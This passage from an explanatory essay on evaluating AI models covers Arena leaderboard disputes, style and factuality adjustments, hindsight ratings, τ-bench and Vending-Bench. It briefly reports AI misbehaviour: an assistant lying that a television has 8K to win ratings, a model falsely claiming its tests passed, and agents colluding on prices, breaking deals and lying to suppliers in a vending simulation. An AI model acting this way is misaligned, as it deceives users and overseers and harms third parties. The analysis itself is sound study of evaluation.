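In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how developers used such tests on Arena. They combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Models can answer this question incorrectly, so the counts are approximate.

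The size of the benefit is disputed. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but elsewhere in the same paper they give about 50 points for twenty. The gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ. A gain of 100 points from ten variants implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between their scores, roughly six times the chance error after 1,000 votes.

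In its reply, Arena called the spread in the simulation arbitrary. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. That is plausible for luck alone, because the highest of 50 equally good variants should score about 2.25 standard errors above its true value, or roughly 14 points with 3,000 votes each. But Arena's estimate leaves out the lasting gain from choosing the version that voters like most. Arena regards that gain as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. This is true only if the version voters prefer is also the most useful, and Wen and colleagues found that training on votes can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

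Singh and colleagues also tried private testing on the real site. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from Cohere, without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. This is correct, and a 17-point gap is ordinary for two copies with margins that wide. But a developer allowed to keep only the higher score would still have gained four places.

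Next, they entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well on Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. Chance alone would seldom produce such a large gap, so voters probably did prefer one of the versions.

Neither side of this dispute is neutral. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared in fewer battles than its rivals. Arena was defending its own leaderboard. It said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter several variants, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025.

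### Llama 4 and the rules that followed

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because they did not find it better than models ranked below it. The version on Arena differed from the one Meta had released. Arena's statement of 8 April, reproduced on a software developer's weblog (Willison, 2025), described the Arena version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles, promised to add the public version, and said Meta should have been clearer about the difference.

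More votes would not have corrected this score, because voters may well have kept preferring the customised version. The score misled people mainly because anyone who downloaded Maverick got a different model. If Meta had released the customised version, the score would have applied to the model people downloaded, but they still could not have used it to tell whether the customisation helped them with anything.

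Arena has since tightened its rules. In its 2025 reply, it planned to mark scores as provisional only when a developer had tested more than ten variants at once. Under the current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the score of any model tested anonymously before release remains preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. If a score appears before general release, the developer must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the released version differs.

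The new votes should remove most of the luck from a published score, but not the advantage of having tried many styles on the voters. Developers can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw the variants they don't want. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every variant's score permanently and limiting each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), Willison asked for a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants tested and their scores. Readers could then distinguish a developer whose variants all did well from one that had found a single exceptional variant.

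### Who gets the data

Developers also get data by entering models on Arena. They see the prompts their models receive, and Arena shares conversations with developers whose unreleased models it tests. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of battles. The highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

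Arena also disputed the share of open models, putting it at 40.9% rather than 8.8%. The gap is mostly due to Singh and colleagues' figure of about 9% covering only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

The data can help a developer prepare for later battles, because people often ask the same things. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much such data might help, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested each version on the MMLU exam and on ArenaHard, 500 difficult prompts from Arena, where GPT-4o judged its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

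| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the exam score fell slightly. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the experiment does not show that a model would rise on the live leaderboard. The exam score is also a poor measure of whether people got better help. Arena's prompts come from real visitors, and a model trained on them may have learned to answer such questions better, or only to produce answers that GPT-4o rates highly. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it shows how a developer with more Arena data could do much better on Arena-style tests without any gain in general knowledge.

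Retiring models can also distort rankings. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's official list of retired models named only 47. The share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that left before this rise keeps a score based mainly on English prompts, so one that is good at Russian may rank too low. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the researchers changed the mix of tasks halfway through. Retiring one model at that point produced a different ranking of all four. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, which helps readers spot old scores but does not update them.

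### When the lead is too small to measure

Leading models often have such similar scores that small distortions can change their order. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple formula for how many votes it takes to tell two models apart:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the better model's true win rate minus one half, and n is the number of votes needed, not counting ties. The formula allows a 5% risk of finding a difference between equal models and gives a 90% chance of detecting a real one. A model that wins 60% of the time needs about 260 votes to show its advantage. At 55%, the predicted win rate of November's leader against the fifteenth entry, it needs about 1,050. At 51%, the rate for Gemini 4 Carbon against Gemini 4 Argon, it needs about 26,000. Votes against shared opponents also help compare the two, but Carbon had only 4,255 votes in total.

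Lee writes in the paper's abstract that most comparisons have margins too small for the number of votes people usually collect, but "most" is too strong for the datasets in the paper. Among 34 pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes, only six had a win rate within 10 percentage points of one half, and the typical pair needed just 26 votes. The share of such close pairs was 14.2% in a set of image comparisons and 41% in a set of coding comparisons. The claim does seem a fair description of neighbouring models at the top of a current leaderboard. Lee's main practical advice applies to them: a study that finds no clear winner may have too few votes, so it doesn't show that the models are equally good.

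A few votes can also reverse a very small lead. Carbon's lead over Argon is about one percentage point in win rate, so it would have disappeared if about 43 of Carbon's votes had gone to the other model. The millions of other votes on the leaderboard do little to prevent this, because few of them directly affect Carbon's score.

This also makes cheating easier. In their review of earlier research, Singh and colleagues describe attacks in which people recognise anonymous models from their answers and then vote for the one they want to promote. Arena has defences, such as detecting bots and limiting votes from the same internet address. Singh and colleagues did not have the raw data needed to look for such attacks, so they could not determine how common the attacks are.

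### AutoEval: predicting the votes

On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which estimates a new model's score before enough people have voted. Arena has the new model answer prompts from live battles that another model has already answered. A reward model trained on millions of Arena votes scores both answers and converts the difference into a probability that a person would prefer the new model's answer. Arena then combines these predicted votes with human votes for the other models and calculates a score in the usual way. The process takes less than an hour.

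Arena tested the method by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and using it to score the models released after that date. The resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from later human votes. AutoEval picked the higher-scoring model over 90% of the time when two models' true scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. These are Arena's own figures, but testing on later models was sensible because the reward model could not have learned from votes on them.

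However, the "true" scores in this test come from votes. If voters favour the assistant that hides failed backups, an accurate reward model will also score it higher, and the correlation will be excellent even as users lose their files. Comparing predicted and actual votes can reveal where the reward model mispredicts votes, but not errors it shares with the voters.

Arena suggests using AutoEval to choose the most promising models from a large pool before testing them on people. This would make it much easier to search for the variant that voters will like best. Some variants would be selected because of quirks in the reward model, and testing on people would catch these errors. But a variant that appealed to voters without helping them would pass both AutoEval and the human vote.

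## Improving the vote: style adjustment, fact-checking and later feedback

AutoEval makes votes cheaper to obtain but no better informed. Evaluators have also tried to improve preference scores themselves. They can estimate and subtract the effect of length and layout on votes, check the claims in each answer, or ask users for a rating only after they have seen how the advice turned out.

### Subtracting the effect of style

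In August 2024, the small and cheap GPT-4o-mini ranked sixth on Arena while the much larger Claude 3 Opus ranked sixteenth, which did not match many users' experience. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group behind the site, examined whether presentation was the reason. It added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the length of each answer in tokens, and its numbers of headings, lists and passages in bold. The formula becomes

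P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ_1·z_1 + γ_2·z_2 + γ_3·z_3 + γ_4·z_4))

Here β_A and β_B are the models' strengths. Each z is a measure of how the two answers differ on one feature, and the matching γ is that feature's average effect on votes. For length, z starts as the difference between the two lengths, divided by their sum. A 20-token gap therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then put all four features on a common scale.

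The computer estimates the models' strengths and the style effects at the same time. When two models are compared many times, each sometimes writes the longer answer. If models tend to win more often when their answer is the longer one, length gets a positive γ, and the fit attributes those extra wins to length instead of strength. The adjusted score estimates how a model would do if its answers had the same length and layout as its opponents'.

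Length had by far the largest effect, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. One unit of extra length on the common scale raises an even chance of winning to about 56%, equivalent to 43 points on Arena's scale. Each effect depends on what else is in the formula. When LMSYS left length out, the effect of lists rose to 0.111, probably because longer answers also tend to contain more lists.

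With all four features included, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The leader, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first.

Some biases are safe to remove this way. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left, so Arena added a term for position. An answer's position doesn't affect its usefulness, so the correction removes nothing of value.

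Length is harder to adjust for, because a longer answer may also be a better one. LMSYS gave the example of a model that works through a reasoning problem step by step, which makes its answer longer and more likely to be right. If voters reward the model for being right, the regression will attribute some of that reward to length and subtract it.

The same is true of formatting. Suppose one answer gives the steps for restoring a backup in a numbered list, and another gives an equally long list in which step four deletes the files. The formula contains only counts, so it treats the two lists identically, even though one helps the reader and the other makes a mistake look well organised. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

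Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar adjustment on another voting platform, where users compare two answers during their own conversations. The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. After the adjustment, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write long answers, dropped from first place to fourth.

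Scale AI also adjusted for loading time because users preferred slower answers. It suggested that users took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Adjusting for loading time alone moved a version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second place to seventh. But Scale AI also found that extra reasoning helped Claude models on difficult prompts. Since reasoning takes time, the adjustment may remove some of the credit for better answers along with the bias toward slower ones.

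The adjustment was easier to defend for o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models that often returned plain text because of how Scale AI connected to them. Adjusting for formatting raised their scores. Users would presumably have liked the same models more in a product with better formatting.

Arena later extended its method to emoji and tone, using a Gemini model to sort answers into five tone categories from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When Arena adjusted for tone and emoji as well as formatting, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which Arena thought was because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. For those users, an insulting tone was part of the task, so an adjustment that treats tone as separate from quality would penalize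 a model for doing the task well.

A single average effect of style can also be wrong for a particular kind of work. In August 2025, Arena went back to the standard Bradley–Terry model as the default for its web-search leaderboard, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

### Checking the claims

Style adjustment can reduce the advantage of an attractive wrong answer, but it doesn't penalise the answer for being wrong. On 14 July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that also accounts for factual accuracy, according to its *Product Changelog*. Users can switch it on for the text and search leaderboards.

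Arena draws a random sample of battles and extracts the claims from both answers. It keeps only objective, unambiguous claims that someone could verify on the web, such as the age of the current US president, and excludes opinions on how well he is doing and details about characters in a story. A group of search agents, which are language models that can look things up, then estimates the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using claims it has already verified, so that about 80% of the claims rated at 0.8 should be true.

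Next, Arena averages the probabilities for each answer and turns the gap into a soft win, a number between 0 and 1 in place of an outright victory:

q = 1 / (1 + e^−((t_A − t_B)/T))

Here t_A and t_B are the two averages, and q is A's share of the win. T controls how quickly a gap between the averages becomes a clear win. Arena chose T so that the factual results vary as much as the human votes do.

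Finally, the computer looks for the one set of scores that best fits the votes and the factual results together. It minimises a composite loss:

Loss = (1 − w) × L_votes + w × L_facts + a small penalty on extreme scores

L_votes is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty for predicting the votes badly, and L_facts is the same penalty for the soft wins. The factuality weight w is 25% by default. At 0% the ranking would depend only on votes, and at 100% only on facts.

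Suppose a user asks whether to fix her mortgage rate. Answer A makes five checkable claims, including that central banks push mortgage rates up when they buy bonds. The agents rate the claims at 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.10, an average of 0.70. Answer B makes two claims, rated at 0.96 and 0.94, an average of 0.95. If T is 0.125, then (0.70 − 0.95)/0.125 is −2, and q is 0.12. So on factual accuracy, A gets 12% of a win and B gets 88%.

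The user votes for A. If the current scores give A a 60% chance of winning, the two parts of the loss are:

- Votes: −ln 0.60 = 0.51.
- Facts: −(0.12 × ln 0.60 + 0.88 × ln 0.40) = 0.87.

The composite loss is 0.75 × 0.51 + 0.25 × 0.87 = 0.60, leaving out the small penalty. If every battle between these two models went the same way, A's score would keep rising under votes alone. The composite loss is lowest when A's predicted chance of winning is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.12, or 78%, which still gives A a lead of about 220 points despite its mistake.

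A weight of 25% therefore changes little when voters clearly prefer one model. If Arena checks every battle between two models and one wins 60% of the votes, that model stays ahead unless its average factual result is below 0.20. If it wins 51% of the votes, it falls behind when its factual result is below 0.47. Arena expects that models with poor factuality will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard", which is plausible because the leading models are so close in votes that a modest factual difference can reorder them.

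Many answers contain nothing to check, such as a poem or a refusal. Arena handles these as follows:

| Which answers make checkable claims | Factual result |
|---|---|
| Both | Soft win, from the gap in average probability |
| Only one, and its claims are true on the whole | Tie |
| Only one, and its claims are false on the whole | Loss for the answer that made them |
| Neither | None, though the vote still counts |

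An answer without checkable claims can never lose the factual comparison, so Arena relies on voters to punish models that avoid mistakes by saying nothing useful. The rule also makes the penalty for a mistake depend on the rival answer. If answer B had made no claims, the factual result would have been a tie, assuming that Arena counts an average of 0.70 as true on the whole. A's false claim about mortgage rates would then have hurt A less than it did against an accurate rival.

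### What the fact-checks found

By the launch, Arena had labelled over 2 million claims, more than 1.3 million of them from about 130,000 text battles. At least one answer contained a checkable claim in 76% of those battles, and the average answer contained about five. The agents judged about 87% of the claims in the text arena to be true, and 89% in the search arena.

Even at 87% accuracy, about half of all answers with five claims would include at least one false claim if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in the same answers, so the real share is likely to be lower. Legal and government questions had the lowest accuracy, although Arena describes the differences between fields as slight.

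Arena also compared each model's preference score with its factuality score and found only a weak positive correlation. As the factuality weight increased, OpenAI's and xAI's models tended to rise or hold steady, Anthropic's and Google's tended to fall or hold steady, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Preference scores had risen over time at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's flagship models had also become steadily more factual.

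Remeli and Hardt found a much closer match between pairwise rankings and accuracy, but they asked their judges only about correctness. Their accuracy score also differs from Arena's factuality score, which measures how true an answer's claims are on average. A refusal makes no false claims but satisfies no one, and a thorough answer may solve the user's problem but get a minor date wrong. Some of the weak correlation therefore comes from what Arena chose to measure, so it does not show that voters ignore accuracy.

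In *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), Arena calls the checking "very pedantic" and gives this as a reason not to rank models on facts alone. Arena argues that most people would choose a long, helpful answer that is 90% true over a very short one that is entirely true, unless the stakes were extremely high. The 25% weight is Arena's judgement of a reasonable balance. Users cannot yet change it on the leaderboard, though someone checking drug interactions might want a much higher weight than someone planning a birthday party.

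The averages also give every claim equal importance. If two answers about a medicine each make ten claims, one with a wrong dose scores the same as one with a wrong historical date. An answer can also do harm without making a false claim. The chatbot that suggested stretches and a week's rest for a swollen calf may have been right about every stretch, but it left out the possibility of a blood clot. Checking the claims in its answer would not catch that omission.

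A web search also can't verify what happened on the user's own computer. Arena gives the example of a model that falsely reports that it ran all the tests and they passed. A web search would likewise fail to catch the assistant that hides failed backups.

The agents can also be wrong. Arena's account of the method gives no error rate for them, and when most claims are true, even a low rate can make many of the "false" verdicts wrong. Suppose 92% of claims are true and the agents misjudge 5% of true claims and 5% of false ones. They would mark about 88% of claims as true, close to Arena's figure, but more than a third of the claims they marked false would be true. Arena's adjustment of the probabilities should correct the overall average, as long as the verified claims resemble those on the site, but it can't show which individual verdicts are wrong.

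Errors are likely to be most common on obscure subjects. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a paper on LLM judges, points out that some of the judges' apparent preference for their own answers may come from questions they cannot answer. Arena's agents can use a search engine, but they may have the same weakness where the web has little reliable information. A model that answers many specialist questions could then lose points for correct claims that are hard to confirm.

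### Rating the advice after seeing the result

Even perfect fact-checking would not show what the user did with an answer. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed showing raters what the advice led to before asking how good it was. They designed the method mainly for training models, but they also used later ratings to judge the results.

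They start from the fact that advice is valuable because of the decision that follows. A shopper buying a television who rates an assistant at the end of a chat has to predict how her purchase will turn out, and her prediction depends on what the assistant has just told her. Training on such ratings rewards an assistant for raising her hopes. If she rates it after the television arrives, a false promise no longer improves the rating.

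In outline, the difference is as follows:

- Immediate rating: the expected value of her choice, given what she believes after the chat.
- Later rating: the value of the same choice, given what actually happens or what a simulation predicts.

The assistant influences the user's choice whether she rates it immediately or later, as a good adviser should. But if she rates it later, the assistant can no longer influence the estimate of how that choice will turn out.

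Waiting for real consequences is slow, and letting people suffer bad ones is unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate what happened next. They argue that the simulation can get some results wrong as long as it doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user, because misleading the user then doesn't benefit the assistant.

In the main experiment, a simulated customer wanted a product with a particular feature and had to choose among three options or buy nothing. Only the assistant could see the full product details. In one case, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution, preferably the cheapest. Options A and C had 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, but its resolution was not specified. An assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. An assistant trained on later ratings correctly recommended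 C.

The researchers scored each decision by what they called true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product's score was the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid, so C would score 1 and A would score 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

Two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, were trained on 10,000 comparisons. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, simulated the result of each purchase and chose the better of two conversations. For later feedback, the larger model was told whether the chosen product met the customer's requirement before it compared the conversations.

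With immediate feedback and reinforcement learning, Llama 2's average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its average true utility was −0.71, so its customers would have done better to buy nothing. With later feedback, satisfaction was only 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. A different training method that uses no separate reward model showed the same pattern, with a true utility of −0.51 after immediate feedback and 0.18 after later feedback. The effect was in the same direction in experiments with restaurant recommendations and online courses.

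Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people, who shopped in ten imaginary scenarios. Each participant asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on later feedback |
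|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A leaderboard would record the first row, where the two assistants' ratings differed by only 0.05, well within chance for groups of about 100 people. Once participants knew the result, the gap was more than a full point. This is direct evidence that asking for ratings later can reveal a difference that immediate ratings miss, or reverse one that they show.

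The setting favoured the method, though. Participants could not check the product details, as people buying a real television can by reading reviews or looking at the box. A single required feature decided whether a purchase was good. The purchases were also imaginary and each session took about five minutes, so participants did not experience the lasting effects of a bad choice.

### When the simulated result is wrong

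In the shopping experiments, the full product details were on file, including whether each product had the required feature. No such record exists for advice about health or work, so the simulation has to fill in facts that nobody knows yet. If it wrongly assumes that a swollen calf after a flight is always a strain, the simulated patient will recover after a week of stretches, and the rater will approve of bad advice.

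Liang and colleagues tested how much the simulation's accuracy matters by running it with the assistant's own small model. True utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback. This supports their claim that a rough simulation can remove the reward for deception, but the test used simple questions about product features. When the assistant and the simulation come from the same model, they may share a factual error. The simulated result will then confirm advice based on that error, so training won't correct it, even though it doesn't reward deception.

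The method also depends on whether the simulated customer behaves like a real one. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and Llama 3.1 70B agreed with the majority in all ten. Ten scenarios are too few to firmly establish that the model judges as people do, since a model that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still agree in all ten about one time in 18.

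The value of later feedback also depends on how much the rater learns. One simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained on later feedback told her that A was the only suitable one, and she bought it. Afterwards she learned only that her new dishwasher had adjustable racks, so she had no reason to complain, although she had paid $180 too much. Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of the method. They also tested a version that shows the customer the details of every option, which would have exposed the problem, but in real life people seldom find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

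Time is a further difficulty. The paper proves that a rating becomes more reliable the longer the rater can follow the consequences. If each step counts for a fraction γ as much as the one before, and its value lies between 0 and 1, the consequences after step N can change the difference between two assistants by at most

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, the total possible value is 10. After 20 steps, later steps can shift the comparison by up to 1.1, and after 50 steps by less than 0.05. A shopper may know within a day whether her television has the right resolution, but a student who let a chatbot write her essays may not find out what she failed to learn until an exam months later. A rating collected the next morning would not reflect that.

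## Scoring the finished task: end states, earnings and accepted work

A later rating is limited by what the rater knows about what happened. Evaluators can avoid this problem by choosing tasks with results they can inspect themselves as soon as the model finishes, such as a changed order, a bank balance or a finished floor plan. But they must decide in advance what counts as a good result, and they usually leave out something the user cares about.

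### One return at an online shop

An end-state check compares the final state of a database, file or program with the required state. These checks suit customer service because many requests end in a change to a record. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) used them to test models as service agents for a fictional online shop and airline.

The shop has records of 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The model receives the shop's written rules and 15 tools. Seven tools change the records, for example by cancelling an order, six look up information, one does arithmetic, and one transfers the customer to a human. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the first model can't see. This simulated customer may not behave like a real one.

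In one of the 115 retail tasks, the customer is Mei Davis. She wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she will take whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. Her instruction adds that she is in debt, sad and very brief. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she has to choose. A good agent would do the following:

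1. Confirm who she is, from her email address or her name and zip code.
2. Find the order and look up the prices of the other pet beds and chairs.
3. Work out that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.
4. Tell her both amounts and get an explicit "yes" to the return.
5. Record the return of the bottle, with the refund going to her credit card.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the one that the correct return would have produced. The two must be identical. The program also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". The score is

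r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the databases match and r_output is 1 if the messages contain the required information. An agent that exchanges the chair fails, however kindly it treats her. So does one that promises a refund and never records it. A rater who read only the conversation might have believed the promise.

The check covers only the database and the required text. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the shop's rules by recording the return without asking for confirmation and still pass. It could also be rude, or wrongly tell Mei Davis that the exchange saves $54.04 and the return $41.64, and pass as long as it then recorded the right return.

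An exact comparison also requires every task to have a single correct outcome. If an instruction left out how the customer wanted to pay, the customer might give different answers in different runs, and the databases would differ. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo, examined the tasks it rarely or never solved, and rewrote unclear instructions. This makes the scoring fair, but it excludes the many real customers who would be happy with any of several solutions.

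The researchers read 40 failed conversations and traced four of the failures to typos or ambiguities that remained in the instructions, which they then fixed. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page now uses a cleaned subset of the airline tasks for its main results. The test in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) still follows the same basic design. It covers ten kinds of service and includes a task only if a known series of actions leads to exactly the required database.

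### Eight successes in a row

A shop needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues measured this with pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. If an agent attempts each task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is

pass^k = the average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successful ones, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k from all n. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at a task. Of the 45 possible pairs of attempts, 28 contain two successes, so pass^2 for that task is 28/45, or 62%.

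When the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, pass^k is p^k. An agent with a 90% success rate would get eight in a row right 43% of the time (0.9^8). A programmer may care more about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, because she can generate eight programs and keep one that passes her tests, whereas a customer asking for a refund normally gets only one attempt.

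Two agents with the same average success rate of 90% can differ greatly in reliability. One might have a 90% chance of success on every task, while the other always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Their pass^8 scores would be 43% and 90%, respectively. A business would find the second agent much easier to use, because people could handle the tasks that the agent never solves.

GPT-4o was the best model in the original tests of June 2024. It solved an average of 61.2% of retail tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks, and its pass^8 on retail tasks was below 25%. If its chance of solving each retail task had been 61.2%, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. It must therefore have handled some requests almost every time and others rarely.

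Retail success also required little knowledge of the shop's rules. When the researchers removed the rules from GPT-4o's instructions, its retail score fell by only 4.4 points, so it had probably solved most of those tasks with common sense. Its score fell by 22.4 points on the airline tasks, where baggage allowances and refund conditions are much harder to guess.

Scores have since risen a long way. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), a successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecom service in which the customer can also use tools, as when a caller to technical support restarts her own phone. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* ranking with 91.9%, though LLM Stats had not verified any of the 23 results listed. Claude Opus 4.6 was still first, with the same score, in AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* ranking on 20 August. In October, Meta reported an average of 87.1% over four runs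 for Muse Glimmer on the retail tasks, according to LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page.

These numbers depend heavily on the version and the set-up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% overall with GPT-5.2 simulating the customer, according to Steel.dev's *τ-bench* page. On the newer τ³-bench, the best of four models had reached 72.9% by June 2026, according to LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench* page. Even a high average may be too low for a business that needs consistency. A model with a 91.9% chance of success on every task would have a 51% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

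### Money as the score

Mei Davis's request has one right answer and takes a few minutes, but there are many acceptable ways to run a business, and a mistake may not matter until weeks later. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models a simulated vending machine to run and scored them by their net worth at the end.

The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It can search the web for products, email wholesalers, check its stock and balance, and keep notes. A second program acts as a worker at the site, filling the machine, setting prices and collecting the cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, using information about real companies.

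A formula decides what customers buy. GPT-4o first gives each product a normal price, a normal level of sales and a sensitivity to price. The formula then lowers sales if the model charges too much, and adjusts them for the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety on offer. The final score is

Net worth = cash in hand + cash in the machine + unsold stock at its wholesale price

Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. One person also played for five hours through a similar interface, without knowing the task beforehand.

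| Player | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average number of items sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average depends heavily on the three of its five runs in which it increased its money, which must have ended with more than $3,300 on average. With so few runs, one more success or failure could have changed the overall average by hundreds of dollars. There is also only one human result, which isn't enough to show how well people usually do.

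The final balance also shows little about what went wrong. In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock products that had not yet arrived. When that failed, it announced that it was closing the business, and when the $2 daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. The final balance would look much like that of a short run with poor sales. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending test, makes the same criticism of final earnings and notes that other researchers now also trace gains and losses to particular actions.

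Money is still a useful unit because it lets an evaluator combine hundreds of decisions without judging each one. If a model misses an order or sets an unreasonable price, its earnings fall in proportion to the damage. The score can also keep rising as models improve, whereas a test with a fixed list of tasks stops at 100%.

Prices also help when the jobs are separate. SWE-Lancer, a 2025 test by Samuel Miserendino and colleagues, gives models freelance software tasks with their real prices, worth $1 million in total. Suppose one model fixes ten bugs worth $50 each and another builds one feature worth $2,000. The second model has earned four times as much by completing a tenth as many tasks. Earnings may be a better guide than the number of tasks solved for someone with a large software budget.

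However, a price is only what a client agreed to pay. A badly done $50 repair to a payment page could expose thousands of customers' card details, but it would lower the model's earnings total by at most $50. The total also excludes the cost of running the model and of paying someone to check the code.

Scoring by earnings can also miss harm to other people. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a harder version of Vending-Bench that lasts a full simulated year and includes unreliable deliveries, hostile suppliers and customers demanding refunds. The score is the average final bank balance over five runs. Andon Labs, the company behind both versions, has also let models run competing machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported on 3 August that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance in one such test, $11,182, against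 GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

The models could email one another and soon began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and then sold below it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Such conduct lowers a model's balance only if the simulation penalizes it financially. A real owner might face a lawsuit over the price-fixing or lose a supplier who discovered the lies. The $11,182 therefore reflects what made money in this simulation, and a real owner who copied the winning strategy could do much worse.

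### Experts compare complete pieces of work

Much professional work has no correct final database to check against and no price that depends on its quality. An accountant's report may contain the right totals and still be useless to its reader. For such work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) returned to pairwise comparison in *GDPval*, but asked professionals to compare finished jobs.

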